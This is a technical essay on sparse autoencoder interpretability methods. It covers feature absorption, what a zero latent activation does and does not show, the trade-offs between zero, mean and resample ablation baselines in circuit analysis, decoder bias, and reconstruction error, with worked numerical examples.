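If the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, full absorption cuts the average sum of the two latents' activations from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

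The calculation somewhat overstates how much absorption reduces the penalty, because it allows the "short" latent's decoder direction to grow longer as it takes in more of s. Many SAEs hold decoder directions at length one. The sum on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty. TopK designs have no penalty term, but they limit the number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE.

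A specific latent can also read zero because a general one replaces it. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for this reverse case. Suppose an activation contains k kinds of fruit, each made up of a shared fruit direction plus a distinguishing part of size α, and each active latent adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss. Separate latents for each kind reconstruct everything, for a loss of λk. A single fruit latent leaves a squared error of α²k, for a loss of λ + α²k. Of these two options, the single latent has the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three kinds with α at 0.5. If one of the three is banana, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 means that dropping the banana latent in favor of the fruit latent lowers the loss, although the activation has not changed.

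### Features too weak to register

A latent can also miss a feature because the feature is weak, even when no other latent is involved. Suppose a feature has strength s and the latent's decoder direction matches the feature's exactly. If the latent has the value z, the squared error is (s − z)² and the usual sparsity penalty is λz. Their sum is lowest when z is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.15 gets 0, even if the encoder is perfect.

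JumpReLU SAEs usually train with a fixed penalty for each active latent instead. The latent then keeps its full value, but activating it lowers the loss only if s² is greater than λ. For the same λ, the cut-off is about 0.63.

Absorption and weakness in the feature can together bring a latent to zero. In another of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets, the general feature varied in strength. Its latent had the value 1.00 when the feature was present alone at full strength, but 0.22 when the specific feature was present too. When both were present and the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent went to zero.

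### How often the zeros are wrong

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if the probe got the letter right, all the main latents for that letter were at zero, and a single other latent that pointed slightly along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weak rather than zero. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a different token.

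SAEBench measures absorption without ablation, by adding up how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes and calculating the share that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents supply 4 units of the S direction and others supply 6, the score for that token is 0.6. This method works at any layer and includes partial absorption. However, the default settings count any latent that contributes a positive amount, even if it barely aligns with the probe, so some of the score may be incidental overlap.

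Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, applied the SAEBench measures to several models. Before pruning, full absorption averaged 7.5% in Gemma-2-2B, rising from 3.5% in the early layers to 13.7% in the late ones. It averaged 6.5% in Gemma-2-9B and 41.5% in Mistral-7B. The Mistral figure covers only three layers and uses dictionaries from a different developer, so the gap may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. First letters are also unusual features because thousands of specific words imply each one, so the rates for other features could be quite different.

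Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are present at a time, and two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies like the one linking "short" to S. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the feature its decoder direction most resembled, and checked whether the latent was above zero when that feature was present.

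The best SAE design peaked at an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968, so the activations contained the information that the latents missed. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 misses 12% of its feature's occurrences if its precision and recall are equal, and it can miss at most 21%.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a researcher can get more reliable zeros by accepting less reliable activations. Overlap between features helps explain the trade-off. The typical feature in this data has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, and features have an average strength of 4 to 5 when present. A neighbour of strength 5 can therefore add 0.75 to a latent's pre-activation. A threshold low enough to catch the latent's own feature at strength 0.5 would also let the neighbour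 activate the latent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths vary much more, F1 fell for every design.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's cut-off to maximise its F1, while the latents had to use zero. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the question here is whether zero is the right cut-off. A better objection is that the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages each latent to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this deliberately, on the grounds that real dictionaries are also too small. In one way the test is generous to SAEs, since every feature is a linear direction by construction, which may not be true in a real network.

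### Do better dictionaries fix it?

Absorption may be a fault of particular training methods rather than of sparse dictionaries in general. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to remove the incentive for it. A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries trained together, the smallest of which contains only the first few latents. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

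One example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was zero on "Lily" because a separate latent represented that name instead. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary has too few latents to include one for "Lily", so its reconstruction would be worse if the female-words latent were zero there.

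Hierarchical designs seem to work fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues report that they beat other designs by 30–40% on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every other design but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200, and above that they are often no better than the others. They also reconstruct activations a little less accurately.

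Nesting doesn't remove every false zero, though. It protects a general latent from specific latents that only the larger dictionaries contain, but if both enter at the same level, the specific one can still absorb the general one. The SAE that reached an F1 of 0.88 in SynthSAEBench was a Matryoshka SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also conclude that Matryoshka training leaves some of these problems unsolved. They retrained SAEs around a fixed core of 197 encoder directions that had repeatedly proved useful, and the retrained SAEs matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs for absorption.

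### How much a zero is worth as evidence

Recall is the chance that a latent is active when its feature is present. To judge how likely the feature is to be absent when the latent is at zero, one also needs to know how common the feature is. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens and its latent has a precision and recall of 0.88. The latent is at zero on 99% of tokens, and the feature is present on only about 0.12% of those, so inferring absence from a zero is right almost 99.9% of the time.

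That is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right 99% of the time. Researchers also tend to examine a latent on inputs where they have some reason to expect its feature. If they think there is an even chance that the feature is present, a zero lowers that chance to about 11%, which is useful evidence of absence but far from proof.

Even the 11% figure holds only if misses are spread evenly over the feature's occurrences, and absorption concentrates them on particular words. If a latent for words starting with S is always silent on "short", its zero there is no evidence about whether the S feature is present, however high its average recall. The missed words also differ between dictionaries, so a researcher can't learn them once and correct for them. To find out whether "short" contains the S feature, they would have to train a probe or check whether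 any other active latent has a component along the S direction.

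## Setting a latent to zero, to its mean or to another input's value

A latent that misses some occurrences of its feature can still have a sensible baseline. Ablating the latent replaces its coefficient in the sum that makes up the activation, and the result depends on whether the replacement is zero, the latent's mean or its value on another input.

### Changing one term of the sum

To ablate latent i, a researcher replaces the activation x with

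x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where v is the new value, and runs the rest of the model from there.

The simpler method of editing the latent, decoding, and passing on the reconstruction also discards the reconstruction error. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60. Passing on the unedited reconstruction lowers this to 0.45, and setting the latent to zero as well lowers it to 0.40. The latent seems to account for the whole drop of 0.20, but 0.15 of it comes from the missing error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by treating the error as another component of the network and keeping it at its actual value while they edit a latent, so x′ and x differ only along dᵢ.

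The other latents keep their actual values because the formula doesn't involve running the encoder again on x′. Doing so would probably change some of them, since their encoder directions overlap with dᵢ. The intervention therefore changes one term in a description of the activation, and the result isn't always what the network would have computed if the feature had been missing from the text.

With a cross-layer transcoder, the researcher also has to choose which layers to edit. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, change the latent's contribution to each MLP output in that range, and run the model onwards from the last of those layers. In many of their experiments, they set latents to the negative of their original values rather than to zero. A latent at 10 becomes −10, which this kind of encoder cannot output and which is twice the change that zeroing would make. Like zeroing,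 this leaves an inactive latent unchanged, because the negative of zero is zero.

### One latent on two tokens

Suppose a latent has the value 10 on 2% of tokens and zero on the rest, so its mean is 0.2. The table shows how much each baseline adds along the decoder direction on a token where the latent is active and on one where it is inactive.

| Baseline | Latent at 10 | Latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|
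| Zero | −10 | 0 |
| Mean | −9.8 | +0.2 |
| Value on an input where it is silent | −10 | 0 |
| Value on an input where it is active | 0 | +10 |

Setting the latent to zero or to its mean has almost the same effect on the active token. On the silent token, zero ablation leaves the activation unchanged, while mean ablation adds a small amount of the feature. Resampling usually matches zero ablation, because the latent is zero on 98% of other inputs. In the other 2% of draws, resampling changes nothing on the active token and adds the full feature to the silent one.

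If the encoder uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, the latent never takes the value 0.2. This probably matters less than it seems, because later layers receive the activation vector, not the latent. Other features whose directions overlap with dᵢ regularly add small amounts along it, so an extra 0.2 is unlikely to be unusual.

The small changes that mean ablation makes on tokens where a latent is silent can add up. If a latent has an activation of 10 on 20 of 1,000 tokens and is silent on the rest, its mean is 0.2. Zero ablation moves the 20 activations by 10 each, for a total of 200. Mean ablation moves them by 9.8 each, for a total of 196, and moves the other 980 by 0.2 each, for another 196. Half of the movement under mean ablation therefore happens on tokens where the latent was silent. The same is true for a latent of any density, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero.

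### The zero inside attribution scores

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers often estimate the effects of ablation instead of running every one. The usual shortcut is attribution patching. The researcher chooses a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of one word minus that of another, and computes its gradient gᵢ with respect to each latent, which is how fast the measure rises as the latent rises. The estimated effect of changing the latent to v is

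(v − fᵢ(x)) × gᵢ

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the latents at once. When v is zero, the estimate becomes −fᵢ(x) × gᵢ. Activation times gradient, a measure of how much a latent contributes, is therefore the estimated effect of zero ablation with the sign reversed. A researcher who ranks latents by this score has chosen zero as the baseline, even without ablating anything.

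An inactive latent always has a score of zero, however large its gradient. The gradient can be nonzero because it depends on how the later layers respond to the direction dᵢ, and they can respond to it even when the latent is inactive.

Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A hypothetical latent for plural nouns might be 0 on the first phrase and 10 on the second, with a gradient of 0.3 on the first. Its estimated effect on "The teacher" is 0 with a baseline of zero, but 3 with a baseline taken from "The teachers". Both estimates are correct, because removing an inactive latent does nothing, while activating it would make the model favour "are".

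The estimate also assumes that the gradient is constant between the old value and the new one. If the measure is the latent's value squared, divided by 10, then at a value of 10 the measure is 10 and the gradient is 2. The estimated effect of zero ablation is therefore −20, while the true effect is −10. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. In this example, those points are the integers from 0 to 9, the average gradient is 0.9, and the estimate is −9, which is much closer to the true effect. The last step still multiplies by the difference between the two values, so inactive latents still score zero when the baseline is zero.

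Zero is also built into the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which trace how a model reached an answer on one prompt. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the prompt. Each latent's pre-activation is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. An edge of 2 means that the target's pre-activation would fall by 2 if the source went to zero and no other source changed. The target's activation could fall by more. If its pre-activation is 2.5 and its threshold is 1, losing 2 takes it below the threshold, and its activation drops from 2.5 to 0.

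One could draw the same graph with the mean as the baseline, replacing aₛ with aₛ minus the source's mean. Edges from active latents that rarely activate would hardly change, but nearly every inactive latent would gain a small edge. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A baseline of zero removes the rest from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out assumes that only active latents matter to the mechanism, which isn't always true.

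### What researchers chose, and why

Marks and colleagues used all three baselines, depending on the data they had. To find circuits for subject-verb agreement, they used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, so they could take each latent's new value from the other sentence. For texts labelled by profession, and for behaviours they discovered automatically, they had only single inputs, so they set latents to zero.

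To score the agreement circuits, they set everything outside the circuit to its mean at the same position in the sentence. A faithfulness score of zero therefore corresponds to a model that has information about the task but not about the particular sentence. On this scale, about 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's.

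Zero and mean ablation can differ on a test set designed to activate a latent, even if that latent is rarely active on ordinary text. For example, a latent for plural subjects might be active on very few tokens of ordinary text. In a dataset where half of the sentences begin with a plural subject, it could have an activation of 10 on the plural subject nouns and 0 on the singular ones, with a mean of 5 at that position. Zero ablation would then lower the activation by 10 in the plural sentences and leave the singular ones unchanged, while mean ablation would lower it by 5 in the plural sentences and raise it by 5 in the singular ones.

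*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) also used position-specific means. One of its tasks was predicting the output of short pieces of Python code. In a reply to a reader, Caples explained that with mean ablation, a circuit includes only what changes between examples. Latents that indicate "this is Python" are active on every prompt in the task, so setting them to their means has no effect and they are left out of the circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include every latent the task relies on.

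Suppose a Python latent is at 8 on every prompt in the task. Its usual value is 8 on these prompts but 0 on ordinary text, which fits Hitchcock's view that defaults depend on context. Zero ablation measures what the model would do without this latent's signal that the text is code, and the model might well start writing prose. Mean ablation leaves the latent at 8, so it has no effect, which is what a researcher wants when studying how the model chooses between two possible outputs of a program. But a circuit found this way can't explain how the model identified the text as Python.

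Setting a latent to zero raises a different problem when the latent varies within the task. In some of the Python prompts, the code looks up a key in a dictionary. The model predicts the key's value if the key has appeared before, and an error message otherwise. Caples and colleagues found that Gemma 9B relies on latents that detect repeated tokens. Setting these latents to zero should therefore push the model towards the error message, because on this task their inactivity indicates that the key is missing. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing, and it can happen even when zero is a normal value for the latent. Using a mean halfway between the latent's values in the two cases favours neither answer as clearly, although the latent may never take that value.

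Sometimes zero is the only practical choice. Position-specific means require prompts that share a template, so that the fifth token, for example, plays the same role in each, whereas setting a latent to zero requires no other data. Caples and colleagues expected to have to use zero ablation on tasks without a template, and regretted this because many of the more complicated tasks lack one.

Recent circuit work also still uses zero ablation. Li and Subramani set circuits of attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons to zero, and repeated their experiments with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. Removing a task's own circuit of latents reduced accuracy on that task more than removing another task's circuit did, by an average of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy.

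Zero ablation probably makes it easier for latents to pass this test. If the latents that matter for one task are inactive on another task's prompts, setting them to zero there changes nothing. Inserting their means from the first task would have added activation that those prompts don't produce. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neurons had a difference of 29.7%, and neurons in this model are rarely exactly zero.

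### Zero and mean ablation in the same experiment

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied both baselines for single latents. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE for the residual stream at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's language and subtracting two-digit numbers. They kept the reconstruction error, edited one latent at every token except the first, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

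One of Guo and colleagues' prompts was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the answer's log-probability across prompts. Setting the top latent to zero raised the probability only to 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both effects fairly well. On the standardized scale they used, it predicted 0.012 for the first latent and 0.224 for the second, and the true values were 0.015 and 0.201. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results are similar.

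Among zero ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. It predicted the size of the effect less reliably in the two Gemma models, where predicted and actual effects had average correlations of 0.60 and 0.57, than in GPT-2 (0.94) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.97). These figures are for zero ablation only. The percentages exclude prompts on which the latent never activated, where the predicted and actual effects are both exactly zero.

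In another experiment, Guo and colleagues pushed the activation at the last token along each latent's direction and tested how far the gradient stayed accurate. For a push as large as the latent's maximum activation, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents, depending on the model. At five times that distance, it was wrong by that much for 65% to 74% of them. Zero ablation never moves a latent by more than its maximum, so it mostly stays within the range where gradients are useful. However, the test averaged pushes in both directions, which can hide some of the curvature that affects a push in one direction.

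Guo and colleagues got different results with the two baselines when they tried to predict ablation effects from correlations instead of gradients. They fitted a straight line relating the answer's log-probability to the projection of the last token's activation onto the latent's decoder direction. To predict an ablation's effect, they multiplied the line's slope by the change that the ablation makes at the last token.

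Under zero ablation, this method predicts no effect for any latent that is inactive at the last token, even if its activation earlier in the prompt is important. Guo and colleagues counted the latents that never fired at the last token but still had a noticeable effect according to the gradient. They found none under mean ablation, but under zero ablation they found 15 among 46 combinations of latent and task in GPT-2, 67 among 230 in Gemma-2-2B, 130 among 457 in Gemma-2-9B and 1 among 23 in Llama-3.1-8B.

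This difference arises because mean ablation adds a small amount on tokens where the latent is inactive. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on "Turkey" and is inactive on the other four tokens that the researchers edit. If every prompt in the task follows this pattern, the latent's mean activation is 2. Zero ablation subtracts 10 at "Turkey" and changes nothing else. Mean ablation subtracts 8 at "Turkey" and adds 2 at each of the other tokens, including the last, so the straight-line approximation now predicts an effect.

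The new predictions weren't very good. In Gemma-2-2B, the number that matched the gradient's direction rose from 81 to 104, but the number that disagreed rose from 26 to 66. The contrast between the baselines also depends on Guo and colleagues' use of a single mean for each task. With a separate mean for each position, a latent that never fires at the last token has a mean of zero at that token, so the two baselines make the same edit there.

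### When rarity makes the choice unimportant

A rare latent's mean is so close to zero that, on a token where the latent is active, setting it to zero and setting it to its mean are nearly the same edit. A researcher studying what such a latent does when it fires can therefore use either baseline, provided the latent is also rare in the data used to compute the mean.

Rarity doesn't help in the same way when the researcher averages the effect over all tokens. Using the gradient estimate, Guo and colleagues split the average effect into two parts. In a simplified form with one token position,

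average effect of zero ablation ≈ −m × ḡ − c

average effect of mean ablation ≈ −c

where m is the latent's mean, ḡ is the average gradient, and c is the covariance between the latent's value and the gradient. The covariance is positive if the output is more sensitive to the latent on tokens where the latent is high.

Suppose the latent is at 10 on 2% of tokens, and the gradient is 0.5 on those tokens and 0.1 on the rest. The average effect is −0.100 for zero ablation and about −0.078 for mean ablation, a difference of 22%. If the latent is ten times rarer, both effects shrink about tenfold, but the difference is still 20%. The mean falls as the latent gets rarer, but mean ablation adds it to more silent tokens. If the gradient were the same on every token, mean ablation would have no average effect, whatever the latent's density. If the later layers did not respond to very small changes,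 the additions on silent tokens would have no effect and the two averages would nearly agree.

In Guo and colleagues' zero ablations, the covariance was the larger part for 52% of the combinations of latent and task in GPT-2, but for only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. For most combinations in Llama, the larger part was therefore the one that disappears if each latent is set to its own mean. Their mean ablations didn't remove it, because they averaged the effects over prompts with the same answer but calculated each latent's mean over the whole task. For example, a latent for the Turkish language might be active on every prompt about Turkey and on few others, so its mean over the task would be far below its usual value on prompts about Turkey.

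The choice also matters more when researchers ablate many latents at once, such as when they test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents where 40 are active on each token with a value of 10, the average latent would have a mean of 0.025, and setting a single inactive latent to that value should make almost no difference. But the means of all 16,000 latents would add up to 400, the same as the total activation on any real token. The decoder directions differ, so the latents' contributions partly cancel, but their sum can still be large. Setting every latent to its mean gives the average reconstruction, while setting them all to zero leaves only the decoder bias.

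## What remains when every latent is zero: decoder bias and reconstruction error

When every latent is zero, the reconstruction is just the decoder bias. The network hardly ever produces this state, even though zero may be normal for each latent separately.

### Common zeros, rare silence

Take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an average density of 0.006. A typical latent is zero on 99.4% of tokens, and L0 is about 98. If every latent had this density and fired independently of the others, the chance of them all being silent on a given token would be

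0.994¹⁶³⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴³

A lottery works in a similar way. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it doesn't follow that nobody will win.

Real latents don't fire independently, so the true chance that every latent is zero could be much higher, though it is surely still tiny on ordinary text. In a TopK dictionary this practically never happens, because the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on every token.

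According to Hitchcock's principle, a variable takes its default value when all its causes take theirs. If zero is each latent's default, the layer's default should then be the decoder bias. This is awkward because the decoder bias might be a resting value, but it isn't a value the layer usually takes.

Zeroing a single latent can also create an abnormal state if other latents were canceling part of its output. Suppose one latent writes (5, 3) and another writes (5, −3), so together they reconstruct the vector (10, 0). Zeroing only the first leaves (5, −3), which changes the second component from 0 to −3.

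Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of this in models where a few enormous values put most of the activations' variance along one direction. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed that direction from dozens of latents only partly aligned with it. In the five most affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 latents that did the most damage when zeroed had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no match.

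To find the source of the damage, they removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models tested, as expected if zeroing a latent breaks a cancellation. The problem depends on how the SAE is trained. When they added a penalty on the latents' values in GPT-2, the share of top latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%.

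### What the layer outputs in that state

Suppose an SAE has a decoder bias of (3, 1) and two latents. The first has the decoder direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10 on 20% of tokens. The second has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 5 on 40% of tokens. Both are zero on all other tokens, so each has a mean activation of 2. On one token, only the first latent is active and the reconstruction error is (0.5, −0.5).

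| What the next layer receives | Vector |
|---|---|
| The true activation | (13.5, 0.5) |
| All latents at zero, error kept | (3.5, 0.5) |
| All latents at zero, error dropped | (3, 1) |
| All latents at their means, error dropped | (5, 3) |
| The whole activation set to zero | (0, 0) |

Each of the last four rows could be mistaken for "the layer with nothing in it". The decoder bias differs from the average reconstruction by the sum of the latents' average contributions, which is (2, 2) here.

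Centring the data doesn't remove the difference. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical commentary on SAEs, notes that researchers typically subtract the average activation first, so the SAE models only departures from it. With all latents at zero, the output is the average plus whatever bias the SAE has learned. How much of the output counts as bias is also partly a convention, since one can move a constant amount between a latent and the bias.

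The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues has no decoder bias. If all the latents that contribute to an MLP's output are zero, the predicted output is exactly zero and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Silencing all of these latents is therefore the same as zeroing the MLP's output. The two operations are very different for an SAE that reads the residual stream, where a zero vector erases everything that earlier layers added.

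A skip transcoder has a second route from input to output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) defines it as

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

When training starts, W₂ and W_skip are zero and b₂ is the average MLP output, so the transcoder returns that average for every input. After training, the output with every latent at zero is W_skip x + b₂, which varies with the input. For example, if x is a single number, W_skip = 2 and b₂ = 1, an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives −3 with no latent active. The latents may therefore never capture the parts of the MLP's behavior that a linear map can imitate.

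### The zero in "loss recovered"

To test a dictionary, researchers often replace the true activation with the reconstruction and measure the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. A common score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction did no harm, and 0 means it was as bad as a vector of zeros.

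Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, report that inserting an SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the residual stream raised it above 10. They put the loss recovered at about 97.5%, even though the model's perplexity rose noticeably, from about 17.8 to 21.3. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream practically destroys the model, raising its loss close to the 10.8 it would have if it gave all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens the same probability. If the reference were instead an intervention with a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 91.5%.

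Gao and colleagues object to zero ablation as a baseline because even a very poor reconstruction can score well against it. They prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. When they inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This measure makes a dictionary look much worse and is probably more informative, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for models of the same kind.

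The choice of reference matters less when researchers compare SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. Zero ablation can't change their ranking, because L_zero and L_original are the same for all of them. It matters more which reference researchers choose when they compare different layers or decide whether a dictionary is good enough to trust.

Researchers still disagree about which reference to use. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the batch mean, on the grounds that zeroing the residual stream produces activations unlike any the model normally has and exaggerates the damage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the zero vector. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs released by Google DeepMind, reports the increase in loss directly, so no reference has to be chosen. For reconstruction error, its reference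 is the error from always predicting the dataset mean. None of these measures uses the decoder bias as a reference, although an SAE outputs the decoder bias when all its latents are zero.

### An error with no off state

A dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so without pressure towards sparsity it could learn to copy its input with no error, but the copy would explain nothing. Sparsity pressure prevents this exact copying, so sparse dictionaries have some error on essentially every token.

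Unlike a latent, the error has no threshold that holds it at zero. Its average should be close to zero if training has fitted the decoder bias well, because adjusting the bias would remove any constant error. The error on individual tokens can still be large, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average. The error adds nothing when it is zero, but it is rarely zero, and zero is not its default state.

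The error is partly predictable from the original activation, so it isn't just noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the best linear map from activation to error explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error for SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models.

A small example shows why a linear map can predict some of the error from the activation. Suppose an activation is (s, t), where s and t are the strengths of two features, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is (0, t), which a linear map can compute exactly. Now suppose that the latent stays at zero until s reaches 0.5 and reconstructs s perfectly above that. The error is then (s, t) when s is below 0.5 and (0, t) when it is above, and no linear map can reproduce that change. A feature too weak to activate its latent can therefore contribute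 to the part of the error that a linear map misses.

Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, presumably because it learns directions it had lacked.
- **Linear error** is what a linear map can still predict at very large widths, if the trends they measured continue.
- **Nonlinear error** is what the linear map can't predict. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries with the same L0 grew.

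They suspect that the nonlinear part comes mostly from the SAE's own approximations and contains few features that a larger dictionary would learn. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linearly predictable error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A better algorithm for choosing the latents' values left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which suggests that the encoder is not the only cause.

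Whatever its origin, nonlinear error affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the amount they restored.

Later dictionaries can still leave large errors. In a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that the latents explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The figures differ because that direction accounts for nearly 99.9% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Their dictionaries had only four latents per activation dimension, so we can't infer from these results how much error would remain in a much wider one.

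### Are the errors unusually harmful?

Engels and colleagues also recount an earlier dispute about whether SAE errors damage a model more than their size would suggest. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random changes that moved the activation by the same distance. The reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more, as if the SAEs were systematically dropping information the model needed.

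Two follow-up studies that year moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. A likely explanation is that most random directions have little effect on later layers, whereas two real activations differ in ways that the model uses.

Gurnee's result therefore depended on the reference point, much as the result of an ablation does. The later finding suggests that SAE errors do about as much damage as other changes of the same size along directions in which real activations vary, which doesn't make them harmless.

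### Errors inside a circuit

Marks and colleagues also tested their subject-verb agreement circuits without the error terms. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any circuit could restore. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less harm.

*Gemma Scope* suggests that a similar pattern in its results arises because a single MLP or attention layer usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in the layer's output is a small error in the total. But an error in the residual stream itself affects everything that later layers read.

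The errors weren't enough to produce the behaviour by themselves, though. When Marks and colleagues ablated a few components of the circuit and left all the errors in place, the model could no longer choose the right verb. The latents had captured something essential, at least for subject-verb agreement.

Ameisen and colleagues include reconstruction errors as separate nodes in their attribution graphs. For each prompt, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. Their replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

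These error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An edge into a latent measures how much an earlier part of the model contributes along the latent's encoder direction. An error has no encoder direction because it is just the MLP output minus its reconstruction. The error does depend on earlier activations in the real network, but the graph can't show how.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the resulting gap with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the direct input to each important node comes from sources other than error nodes.

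Suppose a token influences one latent, which influences a second, which influences the output. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps, completeness is 0.8. But only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the influence traces back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.51.

| Dictionary with 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
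| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of dictionary have almost the same completeness, so the large gap in replacement seems to come mostly from the longer paths. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, both close to the measured scores.

Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence traces back to errors, although the average reconstruction error is only about 11.5%. The calculation ignores whether each influence is positive or negative, so influences that would cancel still count in full. Errors therefore don't necessarily determine 39% of the answer.

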